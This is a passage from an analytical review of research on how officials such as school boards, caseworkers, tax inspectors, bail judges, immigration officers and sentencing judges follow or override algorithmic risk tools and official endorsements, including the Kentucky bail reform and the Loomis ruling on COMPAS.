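Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, tested whether automation bias also appears in administrative decisions, which are very different from flying a plane. They asked people in the Netherlands to act as school board members deciding which two of three new teachers to keep. Real Dutch boards include parents and other lay volunteers, so the first two experiments used ordinary citizens. The third used civil servants.

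Participants saw a short written evaluation of each teacher from a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted the teacher's future performance. Half learned that a machine learning algorithm had produced the scores, and half learned that human consultants had produced them. The scores always conflicted with the evaluations. The teacher with the lowest score, a 4, had a good or mixed evaluation, while the teacher with the bad evaluation had a higher score. Participants who followed the scores would dismiss the teacher with the 4.

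| Share who followed the score | Score from an algorithm | Score from human experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 605 citizens | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| 904 citizens | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% |

Citizens followed advice from the algorithm and from the experts at almost the same rate. In the two citizen samples combined, calling the source an algorithm is unlikely to have raised the share who followed the advice by more than about four percentage points. Civil servants followed the algorithm significantly less often than they followed the experts.

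Even these low rates may overstate the score's influence. In the first experiment, 11.5% of participants given the algorithm dismissed the teacher it ranked last, but 11.2% dismissed a teacher whom neither source ranked last. Some participants who appeared to follow the score may therefore have chosen carelessly or for reasons unrelated to the score.

All participants also read that the score had "proven highly effective", with an accuracy rate of 95%. This was close to an official endorsement, although it did not come from an authority. Because everyone saw the claim, the experiment cannot show how much it influenced them. But roughly nine in ten still overrode the score, which is some evidence against the idea that officials will defer to any tool with an impressive test result.

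It is less clear that participants in the school board task were right to override the score. In the flight task, the gauges were always correct, so following the aid when it contradicted them was a mistake. The school board task had no correct answer. If the score really was right 95% of the time, some participants may have relied on it too little.

### Following advice that fits a stereotype

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also tested for selective adherence, their term for a tendency to follow advice when it matches a stereotype about the person. In the second and third experiments, the teacher with the lowest score had a typical Dutch surname for some participants and a common Moroccan one, El Amrani, for others. This part of the analysis covers only participants of Dutch descent.

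| Share who followed the score | Dutch name | Moroccan name |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Citizens, algorithm | 10.6% | 11.6% |
| Citizens, human experts | 6.2% | 12.9% |
| Civil servants, algorithm | 5.9% | 2.7% |
| Civil servants, human experts | 10.7% | 7.1% |

Among citizens overall, 12.3% followed the score when it counted against the teacher with the Moroccan name and 8.6% when it counted against one with a Dutch name. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc conclude that people follow advice selectively whether it comes from a human or a machine, but the evidence for this is fairly weak. The difference is statistically significant only in a one-sided test, which they had planned in advance, and most of it comes from the group that received human advice. Among citizens who saw an algorithm's score, the difference was one percentage point. The experiment had too few participants to show whether this difference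 depends on the source of the advice.

Civil servants, by contrast, were less likely to dismiss the teacher with the Moroccan name. They took part in February 2021, weeks after the Dutch government had resigned over a benefits scandal. The tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud, using an algorithm that treated nationality as a risk factor. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made officials wary both of algorithms and of ethnic discrimination. A third of the civil servants mentioned it when asked for an example of a public body using algorithms. Among the 498 who had not known that public bodies used algorithms, 6.9% followed the algorithm and 8.8% the experts, a difference that could easily be chance.

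This explanation is plausible, but there is no survey of the same officials from before the scandal to compare with. People who know about government algorithms may differ from those who don't in other ways, and officials on a panel linked to their employer may have wanted to appear unprejudiced. If the scandal did cause the wariness, it could fade with time, and an agency that introduces a newly certified tool in a quieter period might see more deference than these officials showed.

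### Caseworkers, tax inspectors and social workers

In the Swiss canton of Fribourg, the public employment service gave caseworkers a statistical model's predictions of how long newly registered job seekers would be out of work, to help direct early support to people at risk of long unemployment. Arni and Körtner (2026), in *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment*, studied 3,183 job seekers and 86 caseworkers in 2013 and 2014. Each caseworker made their own prediction first, then saw the model's for a randomly chosen half of their cases.

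The predictions changed caseworkers' beliefs only modestly. In the 1,174 cases with a second survey, about three months later, caseworkers had revised their expectations by similar amounts whether or not they had seen the model's prediction. By then they had learned a lot from the job seekers, which could have hidden an earlier effect.

The predictions changed caseworkers' behavior, but in the opposite direction to what the service wanted. Caseworkers became more likely to arrange a second meeting within a month with people predicted to find work quickly, and those people left unemployment sooner. People predicted to stay unemployed for a long time got no comparable increase in attention.

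Arni and Körtner attribute this to fear of blame. If a supervisor can see a prediction of a short spell of unemployment, a long one looks like the caseworker's fault. In their model, a caseworker expects a job seeker to need *b* days without extra help, and the supervisor tolerates a spell of up to *κp* days, where *p* is the prediction and *κ* is the allowance the supervisor makes. To avoid blame, the caseworker must shorten the expected spell by a share *e* = 1 − *κp*/*b*. If *κ* is 1 and the caseworker expects 100 days, a prediction of 80 days requires a cut of 20%, which may be achievable. A prediction of 120 days requires no cut. A prediction of 20 days requires a cut of 80%, and the caseworker may decide it isn't worth trying.

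The model fits the finding that extra meetings were most common when both the prediction and the caseworker's own estimate were short. But Arni and Körtner built it to explain results they already had, and they assumed that supervisors looked at the predictions. If the model is right, an algorithm can distort officials' work even when they have complete discretion and little trust in its predictions. A certificate could then increase the pressure on caseworkers by making the prediction look like a fairer standard for judging them.

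The caseworkers had good reason not to change their minds much. The model had seemed promising on the data used to build it, scoring 69% to 90% on a measure of how well it classified cases. In use, it explained less than 1% of the variation in how long people were unemployed, compared with 3.3% for the caseworkers' own guesses. Its predictions still pointed in a helpful direction about 60% of the time. A certifier who relied on the earlier results could have issued an accurate certificate for a tool that predicted worse than the caseworkers using it.

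Tax inspectors in Senegal resisted an algorithm more openly. *Algorithms and Bureaucrats* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which inspectors chose half of the country's annual audits and a transparent risk-scoring rule selected the other half. The algorithm's audits were 18 percentage points less likely to take place than the inspectors' audits. Brockmeyer notes in an earlier abstract that observable differences between the cases cannot explain this gap.

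The two methods picked very different firms. In early project slides that EDI (2018) published, the desk audits the algorithm chose had an average risk score of 95, compared with 33 for those the tax authority chose and 25 for firms picked at random. Only 33 of the 779 audits were on both lists. Either the inspectors chose badly or they knew things the score left out.

The outcomes suggest the inspectors knew something useful. Bachas and colleagues found that the algorithm's audits detected 89% less evasion than those the inspectors chose, and were less cost-effective. The size of the gap is uncertain because the World Bank version of *Algorithms and Bureaucrats* reports 47%, and Brockmeyer's earlier abstract describes the amounts detected as similar. Inspectors may also have worked harder on cases they had picked themselves, which would make the algorithm look worse than it was. Still, there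 is little sign here that officials deferred to the algorithm.

Snow (2021), in *From satisficing to artificing*, interviewed 13 child-welfare practitioners at four sites in Britain and the United States about three tools that flag children at risk. Two of the tools used machine learning and one applied fixed rules. Nine practitioners combined the tool with their own judgment, five ignored it and one deferred to it, though some fit more than one description. The one who deferred used the rule-based tool. She had said its flags would not guide her decision. But when Snow described a child with five flags, whom the practitioner already knew and had no concerns about, she said she would investigate at once.

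Snow suspects this was partly caution about a child's safety. She found no practitioner who had dropped a case they were worried about because of a low score, which would have been a clearer case of deference. When she described a low-risk child whose case closely resembled one the office had wrongly closed the week before, several people said they would be more careful.

The interviews are weaker evidence than the experiments. Practitioners at two of the sites were not yet using the tool in their daily work, so their answers were hypothetical. Interviewees were also describing their own behaviour, and the pilots with the false fire warning described theirs very inaccurately. Still, the people who ignored the tools gave specific reasons. Many didn't know what data the tool used, and one had followed up a flag at a school only to learn that the child had died. A certificate might reassure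 people with concerns like these.

### How both sets of results can be true

Part of the disagreement comes from the comparison group. Skitka and her colleagues compared people who had an automated aid with people who had none, while Alon-Barkat and Busuioc compared advice from an algorithm with the same advice from human experts. If students would also have obeyed 65% of wrong instructions from a human co-pilot, the first design would still show severe over-reliance, but the second would show no automation bias. It matters little to someone the tool has wrongly flagged whether the official would have followed a human expert just as readily.

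Participants in the Dutch task also could not make omission errors, because they saw all the evidence and had to choose somebody. The flight experiment's cleanest comparison concerned omissions. A fraud investigator who never opens an unflagged claim is more like the student who overlooks a gauge that gives no alert than like the school board member.

Workload differed greatly too. The students faced an event every 40 seconds on average while steering with a joystick, and they had ten seconds to respond to an abnormal gauge before it returned to normal. The school board members made one decision and could take their time over it. Officials with heavy caseloads probably fall between the two, and the same official may accept an algorithm's output on a busy day that they would scrutinise on a quiet one.

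Checking was also unusually easy in the Dutch experiments. The written evaluation appeared beside the score in the same table, so participants could hardly miss the conflict. The students only had to look at another part of the screen, but they had to think of doing so. Caseworkers had already met the job seeker before they saw the prediction, and the inspectors had their own ideas about which firms to audit. An official who has to request bank records or visit a home to find contrary evidence has a much stronger reason to accept the output.

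People may also defer less to tools that they have seen fail. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that pilots and doctors trust automation because they use reliable systems every day, whereas officials have little experience of algorithms or know them through scandals. If so, deference could grow as public bodies adopt better tools. But the students saw their aid fail, and even overestimated how often it did, and they still obeyed most of its wrong instructions. Knowing that a system makes mistakes therefore doesn't help much if people don't watch for them.

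*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) traces automation bias to the user, the design of the system and the organisation around them. If this is right, researchers should not expect to find a general rate of over-reliance among officials.

### The starting point for a certificate

The effect of a certificate therefore depends heavily on how often people follow wrong outputs without one. If a certificate doubled the odds that a person follows a wrong output, a starting rate of 5% would rise to about 10%, while a starting rate of 65%, as in the flight task, would rise to about 79%.

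A certificate may do less damage than this where people already barely check the tool's output, because their checking can't fall much further, and more where officials currently resist the tool. In Fribourg or Senegal, a certificate that persuaded officials to follow the tools would have replaced their own judgment with predictions that were often worse. If the tools had been more accurate, persuading officials to follow them would have improved decisions.

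Skitka's students followed 65% of an automated aid's mistakes, even though the aid had no certificate and the researchers had told them it would sometimes be wrong. An agency whose staff follow a certified tool's mistakes at the same rate therefore can't assume that the certificate is the cause.

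## Kentucky's bail judges and the official recommendation

An agency that introduces a risk assessment tool usually gives officials a prediction and an instruction for acting on it at the same time. Kentucky introduced them years apart. Its bail judges could already find out whether a defendant was low, moderate or high risk before June 2011, when a new law recommended releasing low- and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money. The legislature told judges to consult the tool and what to do with the result, which was a strong official endorsement, though not a certification. Judges who already knew the risk level learned nothing new about the defendant from the recommendation, so any change in their decisions must have some other cause.

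### How Kentucky judges set bail

The Kentucky Pretrial Risk Assessment was a checklist that did not use machine learning. A court officer answered 12 yes-or-no questions about the defendant and added up the points. For example, a pending case counted for 7 points, a missed court date for 2 and an earlier felony conviction for 1. Totals of 0 to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. A defendant with a pending case, a missed court date, misdemeanour convictions and a history of drug abuse would score 13, which is moderate. One earlier felony conviction would bring the total to 14, which is high.

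Within a day of the arrest, the officer phoned a judge and described the defendant and the alleged offence. The officer could mention the risk level but did not give the points. The judge decided within a few minutes whether to require money for release. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, calls a decision that requires no money "lenient bail".

The law took effect on 8 June 2011, after a decade in which Kentucky's jails and prisons had filled up. It did not change how defendants were scored, but officers now had to report the risk level in their phone calls with judges, and a low or moderate level came with a recommendation of lenient bail. High-risk defendants got no recommendation. A judge who disagreed with a recommendation had to give a reason, but a few words such as "flight risk" were enough.

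About 90% of cases were low or moderate risk, yet judges had been granting lenient bail in only 32% of cases. Albright calculates that recommending lenient bail for scores below 4 would have matched what judges were already doing. The state recommended it for scores below 14. It therefore chose a policy of releasing far more people, and could have used the same predictions to support a much stricter one.

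### Before and after the law

Albright analysed about 131,000 first bail decisions from March 2011 to June 2013, while the scoring formula stayed the same. The first method, differences-in-differences, compares the change for low- and moderate-risk defendants with the change for high-risk defendants. If judges had become more lenient in general that summer, high-risk defendants should have benefited too, but they did not. The rate of lenient bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants started at 31% and rose by about 15 percentage points relative to the high-risk group, an increase of about half.

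The bill, which was about 150 pages long, also directed police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offences. That could have changed the mix of people who came before a judge, so Albright excluded the affected offences. A harder problem is that the formula had changed in March, which leaves less than three months of data from before the law, a short period for establishing that the two groups had been following similar trends.

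### Defendants on either side of the cut-off

High-risk defendants also differ from most others in many ways, so Albright's second method focuses on defendants near the line between moderate and high risk. After the law, a score of 13 came with a recommendation and a score of 14 did not, although the two scores imply almost the same risk. Defendants just below the line were 12.7 percentage points more likely to get lenient bail.

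The recommendation explains only part of that gap. Judges also heard "moderate" for defendants just below the line and "high" for those just above it, and those just above more often had a felony conviction. But both differences existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 points. Subtracting the old gap from the new one leaves 6.2 points, which is the differences-in-discontinuities estimate of the recommendation's effect. Judges granted lenient bail in 16% of cases with a score of 14, so 6.2 points is an increase of about 40%.

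Part of the 6.2 points could still come from the risk level, because the law also made officers report it and some judges may not have been hearing it before. To find out how much the risk level contributed, Albright looked at the cutoff between low and moderate risk, where the risk level changes but the recommendation never does.

| Gap in lenient bail at the cut-off, in points | Before the law | After the law | Difference |
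| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moderate or high risk | 6.5 | 12.7 | 6.2 |
| Low or moderate risk | 7.9 | 9.9 | 2.0 |

Suppose judges used the risk level in all cases after the law but in only some cases before it. The share of earlier cases in which they used it should then equal the earlier gap between low and moderate risk divided by the later gap. That is 7.9 / 9.9, or about 80%.

Let *L* be the effect of hearing "moderate" instead of "high". The recommendation's own effect is 6.2 − (1 − *ω*)*L*. *L* is largest if the label explains all of the 6.5-point gap that existed before the law and felony convictions explain none of it, which gives 6.5/0.80, or about 8.1 points. The recommendation's effect is therefore between 4.6 and 6.2 points. Albright's main result, that the recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40% for defendants near the cut-off, comes from this range.

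That range is too narrow because it leaves out the uncertainty in the 80%, which depends on a noisy estimate from less than three months of cases. If judges had used the risk level in only half of the earlier cases, *L* could be as high as 13 points, and the lower end of the range would fall to about zero.

Albright's other check, which does not rely on the 80% figure, covers defendants who faced only a misdemeanour charge and had no risk factors, about 7% of cases. A judge could tell without any tool that these people were low risk, so hearing "low risk" for the first time should have made little difference. Yet the share given lenient bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%. Better information about the defendants seems unlikely to explain this increase.

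### A model of the judge's liability

Albright's explanation is that the recommendation made mistakes less damaging to judges' reputations, which judges care about in the model. If a judge grants lenient bail and the defendant then misses court or gets arrested again, everyone can see the mistake. If the judge requires money and the defendant stays in jail, nobody can tell whether the decision was a mistake. And if the defendant pays and then commits a crime, the judge looks right to have been strict.

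Let *m* be the chance of misconduct after lenient bail and *d* the chance that a defendant who has to pay stays in jail. The judge suffers a cost *c*ₘ from a visible mistake and *c*_d from jailing someone. The judge requires money when

*d* × *c*_d < *m* × *c*ₘ.

In an example with invented numbers, half of the defendants who have to pay stay in jail, and the judge gives jailing someone a weight of 1 and a visible mistake a weight of 5. The judge then requires money from anyone with more than a 10% chance of misconduct. If the judge can say that the legislature recommended release, the weight of a visible mistake might fall to 2.5, which would raise the threshold to 20%. A defendant whose chance of misconduct the judge estimates at 15% would then go home without paying, although that estimate has not changed.

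McLaughlin and Spiess's model includes a penalty for releasing someone against a tool's advice. No Kentucky judge could incur that penalty, because the tool never came with a recommendation against release. Albright adds the idea that following advice protects a judge. According to *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025), Albright suggests that after the law "some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature".

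If a recommendation matters only because it reveals the tool's prediction, judges who already knew the risk level should not have changed their decisions. If it reduces liability, lenient bail should have become more common for low- and moderate-risk defendants and stayed the same for high-risk ones. The data clearly fit the liability theory better.

They do not show that liability was the reason, however, because several other motives would produce the same pattern. Judges may have been following the law. Under *Pretrial release and bail options*, a section of Kentucky's statutes, a court "shall order" release without money bail for a defendant who poses a low risk, and a later bill in the Kentucky legislature contains the same instruction for moderate risk. This language is stronger than "recommendation" suggests, though judges could still depart from it. Having to give a reason, even a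 two-word one, may also have discouraged some overrides.

Judges could also have changed their beliefs about the tool, rather than about the particular defendant. The labels came without probabilities, so a judge did not know how often moderate-risk defendants got into trouble. A judge who learned that the legislature wanted these defendants released might reasonably have concluded that they were safer than the label suggested, or that the tool was better than it had seemed. A certificate could raise trust in the same way. This explanation is weak for defendants with no criminal history and a minor charge, but Albright's evidence cannot rule it out for those near the line between moderate and high risk.

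### Compliance, error and the fading of the reform

The Kentucky evidence shows that judges knew about an official endorsement and changed their decisions because of it. An investigator studying overtrust would also ask whether they made more mistakes as a result. That is unknown, because Albright studied bail decisions and not what defendants did afterwards.

It is unclear what would count as a mistake here, because a recommendation to release moderate-risk defendants reflects a view about how many missed court dates are worth accepting to keep people out of jail, and such a view can't turn out wrong the way a prediction can. Judges who followed the recommendation may have been doing what the legislature wanted. Albright cites a clearer case of judges following wrong recommendations. Bushway, Owens and Piehl studied arithmetic mistakes in the calculation of sentencing guidelines and found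 that when a mistake made the recommended sentence too high or too low, it affected the sentence the judge imposed.

Even so, the median Kentucky judge overrode the recommendation about two-thirds of the time, granting release without money bail to only 37% of low- and moderate-risk defendants (Stevenson and Doleac 2018). Some judges granted it to more than 70% of these defendants and others to almost none. An official endorsement can evidently have a large effect on decisions even when most officials override the tool in most cases.

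The reform also increased pretrial releases much less than one might expect from the change in bail decisions. If judges had always followed the recommendation, the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released before trial would have risen by 37 percentage points. According to Stevenson and Doleac, it rose by four, from 63% to 67%. Many of the defendants who no longer had to pay bail would probably have paid it and been released anyway. Within a couple of years, the release rate was lower than before the reform.

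Bail decisions also moved back toward their earlier pattern. The Intercept (2020) reports that release without money bail rose by 13 points in the months after the law, but more than half of the gain had disappeared by the beginning of 2016. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," said Megan Stevenson, who had published the first study of the reform. Some of that decline came after July 2013, when Kentucky switched to a different risk assessment tool, so old habits may not explain all of it.

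The liability account still does not easily explain the decline, because a judge could blame the legislature for a bad release as easily in 2015 as in 2011. Judges may have found that this excuse protected them less than they had hoped, or they may have complied at first because the law was new and people were watching. In either case, a study done a few months after an agency certifies a tool could greatly overstate the certificate's lasting effect.

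### When judges override

If judges override a tool this often, it matters whether their overrides are right. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined bail decisions in a large mid-Atlantic city where the tool could recommend release or detention. Release rates dropped sharply at the score where the recommendation changed from release to detention, which shows that judges paid attention to the tool. They also overrode it frequently, for both low-risk and high-risk defendants.

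To evaluate those overrides, the researchers needed to know how jailed defendants would have behaved. The city's courts assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. The researchers could therefore use the behavior of people released by lenient judges to estimate how those jailed by strict judges would have behaved. Angelova and her colleagues then compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 70% of defendants, for instance, they estimated how much misconduct there would have been if the algorithm had picked the 70%. This avoids counting judges as more accurate just because they jailed more people.

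On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Nine in ten judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% made overrides that were no better than random. The remaining tenth did better, apparently because they made good use of information the algorithm did not have. When Angelova and colleagues surveyed the judges, this group put more weight on a defendant's mental health, substance abuse and finances, while the others put more on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges were also more likely to jail low-risk people just after hearing a case in which somebody else had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release.

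An endorsement that discouraged overrides would therefore have reduced misconduct in most of these courtrooms, but increased it where the judge was one of the few who could catch the tool's errors. An agency would struggle to exempt those judges in advance, because they were similar to their colleagues in demographics, politics and experience, although far fewer of them had worked in law enforcement.

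The same researchers, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct rates hardly changed. The judges' trust in the algorithm probably didn't rise and fall that quickly. Their reliance on it seems to have depended on how much a visible mistake would hurt them, as both Albright's model and McLaughlin and Spiess's model would predict.

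But a judge who wanted to look tough on crime would also detain more high-risk defendants. Stevenson and Doleac cite evidence that judges hand down harsher sentences as an election approaches, so the candidates may have been responding to voters rather than to the algorithm.

### Immigration officers and a tool that stopped recommending release

Judges are unusually independent, and officials who answer to a superior may respond differently to a recommendation. Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, studied US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) officers, who decide whether to detain people during their immigration cases. The officers use a tool that could originally recommend detention, release or referral to a supervisor. On 5 June 2017, ICE stopped the tool from recommending release and made referrals much rarer. From then on, the tool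 recommended detention in more than nine cases in ten.

Hausman compared decisions just before and just after that date. The share of people released fell from around 10% to around 5%. Officers became only slightly more likely to override a recommendation to detain, although the tool now recommended detaining nearly everyone. When officers decided to release someone, supervisors overruled them more often than before.

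This looks more like over-reliance than anything in Kentucky. A recommendation to detain carried less information after the change, because the tool now recommended detaining people it would previously have recommended releasing. Officers weighing the advice carefully should have started to override it much more often. As Hausman writes, lower-level officials "may do little to calibrate their reliance" on algorithms.

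Yet before the change, the officers overrode the tool's release recommendations well over half the time and virtually never overrode a recommendation to detain, so they were not deferring to the tool in general. Someone who trusted it too much would have accepted both kinds of recommendation. The pattern fits officials who fear blame for a release that goes wrong, but it fits equally well if their agency wants more detention and expects them to cooperate. Hausman thinks the officers' lack of independence may explain why they followed detention recommendations much more consistently than judges in criminal courts do.

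The study also isolates the effect of the recommendation less well than Albright's, because ICE changed the tool's flight-risk scores at the same time. But it does show that an agency can change policy by editing software, without announcing anything. A certificate issued for the earlier version of such a tool would give no information about the later one.

### Whether the public blames judges less

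Albright assumes that judges expect less blame when they follow a recommendation, and some anecdotes support this. Albright mentions reports that judges in New York City regularly told the courtroom they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, a district attorney faced calls for removal after a man out on low bail killed people, and part of the criticism was that the bail did not fit the man's risk assessment.

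Survey experiments on representative samples of Americans mostly contradict the assumption. Participants read about a judge who gave probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then killed a pedestrian while driving drunk again. In some versions the judge decided alone. In others the judge had advice from an algorithm, a probation officer or both, and either followed or rejected it. Participants then rated how much the judge was to blame.

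In the first study, which pooled two samples totaling 2,765 people, participants blamed a judge who had followed the algorithm more than one who had decided alone, by about 9 points on a 100-point scale. They blamed a judge who had rejected the algorithm's advice about 6 points more than one who had decided alone. These two effects did not differ reliably, and advice from a probation officer had much the same effect. In a second study of 1,423 people, the differences were smaller and not statistically significant. Neither study found that following the algorithm protected judges from blame, or that overriding it drew more blame than following it.

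One reason may be that people expect judges to think for themselves. Many participants felt that a judge who followed the algorithm should have relied more on their own judgment, and these participants blamed the judge more. The researchers treat this explanation with caution because factors the study did not measure could have affected the result. They also found that when the judge had rejected the advice, participants who trusted experts most assigned about a third more blame than those who trusted them least. A judge whose voters respect expertise might therefore have some reason to fear overruling a tool.

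These results count against the idea that the public shifts blame onto an algorithm. They are less damaging to Albright's account, which depends on what judges believe about blame. Judges could be wrong about how the public assigns it, and they may care more about a newspaper or an election opponent than about the average voter. If they expected more protection from the algorithm than they got, their disappointment could help explain why the Kentucky reform faded.

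The experiments also varied only the source of the advice and whether the judge followed it, not whether the advice had legal backing, as it did in Kentucky. A Kentucky judge could point to an act of the state legislature, which is a much better excuse than a computer's recommendation. A certificate probably falls between the two, since it officially endorses the tool without dictating the judge's decision. Adding one to the drunk-driving story would be an easy way to test whether it changes how much people blame the judge.

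## Sentencing and police risk scores in Wisconsin, Pennsylvania and Spain

Officials vary widely in how closely they follow state-backed tools. Judges in Kentucky often overrode a recommendation that came from their own legislature, and judges in Pennsylvania mostly ignored a sentencing tool that state law required. Police in Spain, however, reportedly leave a domestic violence score unchanged in about 95% of cases. Wisconsin's highest court approved judges' use of a commercial risk score but ordered written warnings to go with it to prevent overtrust.

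### COMPAS and the Loomis ruling

COMPAS, short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions, is a commercial risk assessment tool from the company Northpointe, now equivant. It uses a defendant's criminal file and an interview to produce three scores from 1 to 10, for pretrial risk, general reoffending and violent reoffending. Northpointe treats the formula as a trade secret. Wisconsin's Department of Corrections chose COMPAS as its statewide tool in 2012. Judges received the scores in the presentence report, which a judge can order for background before sentencing.

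Prosecutors said Eric Loomis drove the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high risk on all three scales. His presentence report cautioned that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether someone went to prison. The judge nevertheless told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as "an individual who is at high risk to the community", and cited the risk assessment as one reason for ruling out probation. The judge sentenced him to a total of six years of confinement and five of supervision.

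Loomis argued that he could not challenge a score whose formula was secret. In the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the justices ruled against him but limited what judges may do with COMPAS. A judge may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. It also may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely under supervision in the community, and the judge must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Every presentence report with a COMPAS score must list these limits, along with five cautions:

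- The formula is secret, so nobody outside the company can see how it weighs each factor.
- The scores can identify groups of high-risk offenders, but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised questions about whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has completed a validation study for Wisconsin.
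- Its makers developed it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

The studies from other states conflicted. New York had found the tool's accuracy satisfactory. In California, a 2007 review could not recommend using it on individuals, but a 2010 study called it reliable. In the 2010 study, the general reoffending scale reached the conventional accuracy standard of 0.70, but the violence scale did not. A value of 0.70 means a 70% chance that the tool scores a random person who reoffends higher than a random person who doesn't, and 0.50 is no better than a coin toss.

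The justices wrote that they could not evaluate this research. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote in a separate opinion that the court's poor understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem. Her colleagues had refused a brief from Northpointe about the tool, although in her view "the court needed all the help it could get". People who were later reassured by the ruling were therefore relying on judges who had admitted that they could not assess the tool.

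Chief Justice Patience Roggensack added that judges may "consider" COMPAS but may not "rely" on it. This is hard to enforce, because a judge who would have granted probation without the score can give the same other reasons for denying probation as a judge who would have denied it anyway. After Loomis challenged the sentence, the trial judge said it would have been exactly the same without COMPAS, and the Supreme Court accepted this. The judge may have been right, but people don't always know what influenced them, and a judge defending a sentence has a strong incentive to say the disputed evidence made no difference.

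### Whether the warnings work

*Criminal Law Recent Case* (2017), a comment in the *Harvard Law Review*, predicted that the warnings were unlikely to make judges meaningfully more sceptical. In *Machine advice with a warning about machine limitations*, Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021) tested the warnings on 878 Americans with jury experience, using fifty past cases in which the researchers knew whether the defendant had reoffended within two years. According to Max Planck Law's summary of the experiment, the warnings changed how likely participants thought reoffending was and how confident they felt, but not whether they granted bail. Participants also got no better at identifying who went on to reoffend. Putting the warnings in plain language and adding that the predictions had low accuracy made essentially no difference.

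The lack of improvement is unsurprising because the five cautions apply equally to every defendant. They might make a judge trust all scores less, but they don't help the judge tell a wrong score from a right one.

Judges could respond differently from lay people. They know more about defendants and have to justify their sentences on appeal, so they might take the warnings more seriously. But they also see the same text in report after report and may stop reading it. A small study of a different tool suggests that extra information doesn't easily change judges' habits. *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022) gave eight judges explanations of how different facts would have changed a defendant's pretrial score. The judges largely ignored these explanations, and additional training did not change their decisions. One judge also said they had been asked to defer to the tool,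 although judges formally have full discretion. An agency that describes a tool as advisory therefore can't be sure that every judge understands it that way.

Wisconsin judges may also have deferred little to COMPAS scores, which would have left little for warnings to correct. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) reports preliminary results from a field experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, on the Public Safety Assessment, a pretrial tool that weighs ten factors. Providing the score had little overall effect on the judge's decisions. The experiment tested a different tool at a different stage of a case, so it is only weak evidence about COMPAS.

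### The ruling as an endorsement

Green argues that the court eased its own worries about risk assessments by calling for judicial discretion, but did nothing to reduce the harm the tools can do. On this view, the court's warnings made COMPAS look safe to use without making it safer. The response from equivant, the company behind COMPAS, fits this argument. Its web page *Wisconsin vs. Loomis* has the subtitle "Court Affirms the Use of COMPAS in Sentencing". The page quotes the court's condition that judges observe the limitations, but an official who reads only the headline would not learn that the court had approved a restricted use of a tool that nobody had validated in Wisconsin.

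The claim that the 2016 ruling legitimised COMPAS is plausible, and the company clearly used the ruling that way, but there is no evidence here that judges followed the scores more as a result. A Wisconsin appeals court had already approved the use of COMPAS at sentencing in 2015, so the 2016 ruling added restrictions to a practice that was already lawful. It also gave defence lawyers an official list of the tool's weaknesses. Comparing Wisconsin sentences before and after the ruling could help show whether it did more to legitimise COMPAS or to limit its influence, but neither Green nor the *Harvard Law Review* comment provides such data.

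### A tool that Pennsylvania's judges ignored

In 2010, Pennsylvania's legislature ordered a risk assessment tool for sentencing, and the state's Sentencing Commission spent most of the next decade developing one. The tool is a simple points scale from 0 to 18. A defendant under 21 gets 5 points for age, for example, and one over 49 gets none. Other points depend on sex, earlier convictions and the type of offence.

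The commission received more than 100 public testimonies, most of them hostile, and removed the most controversial features one at a time. In the final version, judges never see a score. The sentencing form shows "Additional Information" for low-risk and high-risk defendants and "NA" for those in between. "Additional Information" is meant to prompt the judge to order a presentence report, which might reveal that the defendant is a good candidate for an alternative to prison.

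Researchers from Carnegie Mellon University audited the tool in 2019 and recommended dropping the high-risk category because of its low accuracy, or at least raising its cut-off. They also advised against a separate scale for violent crime because it produced too many false positives. The commission raised the cut-off and left out the violence scale, but it kept the high-risk category. The auditors also projected how the tool would affect judges' decisions to order reports, assuming judges would always follow it.

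For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 23 people from Pennsylvania's criminal courts, including 15 judges from five counties. Only two judges regularly consulted the tool, and neither could remember a case where it had affected their decision to order a report. Another judge phoned a supervisor during the interview because they did not believe their county used such a tool. The commission's data showed no corresponding change in how often judges ordered reports.

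Pruss attributes this to how the courts are organised. Counties have established practices for presentence reports, and nearly half the judges did not find the reports useful, often because they could get the same information by talking to the defendant. After the commission's compromises, the tool gave them little information. Judges also knew very little about the tool, partly because the pandemic disrupted the planned training.

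Distrust of algorithms was a secondary reason. Some judges worried about racial bias or about reducing people to numbers, but a small majority supported risk assessment at some stage of the criminal process. Even judges who strongly supported other tools did not find this one useful.

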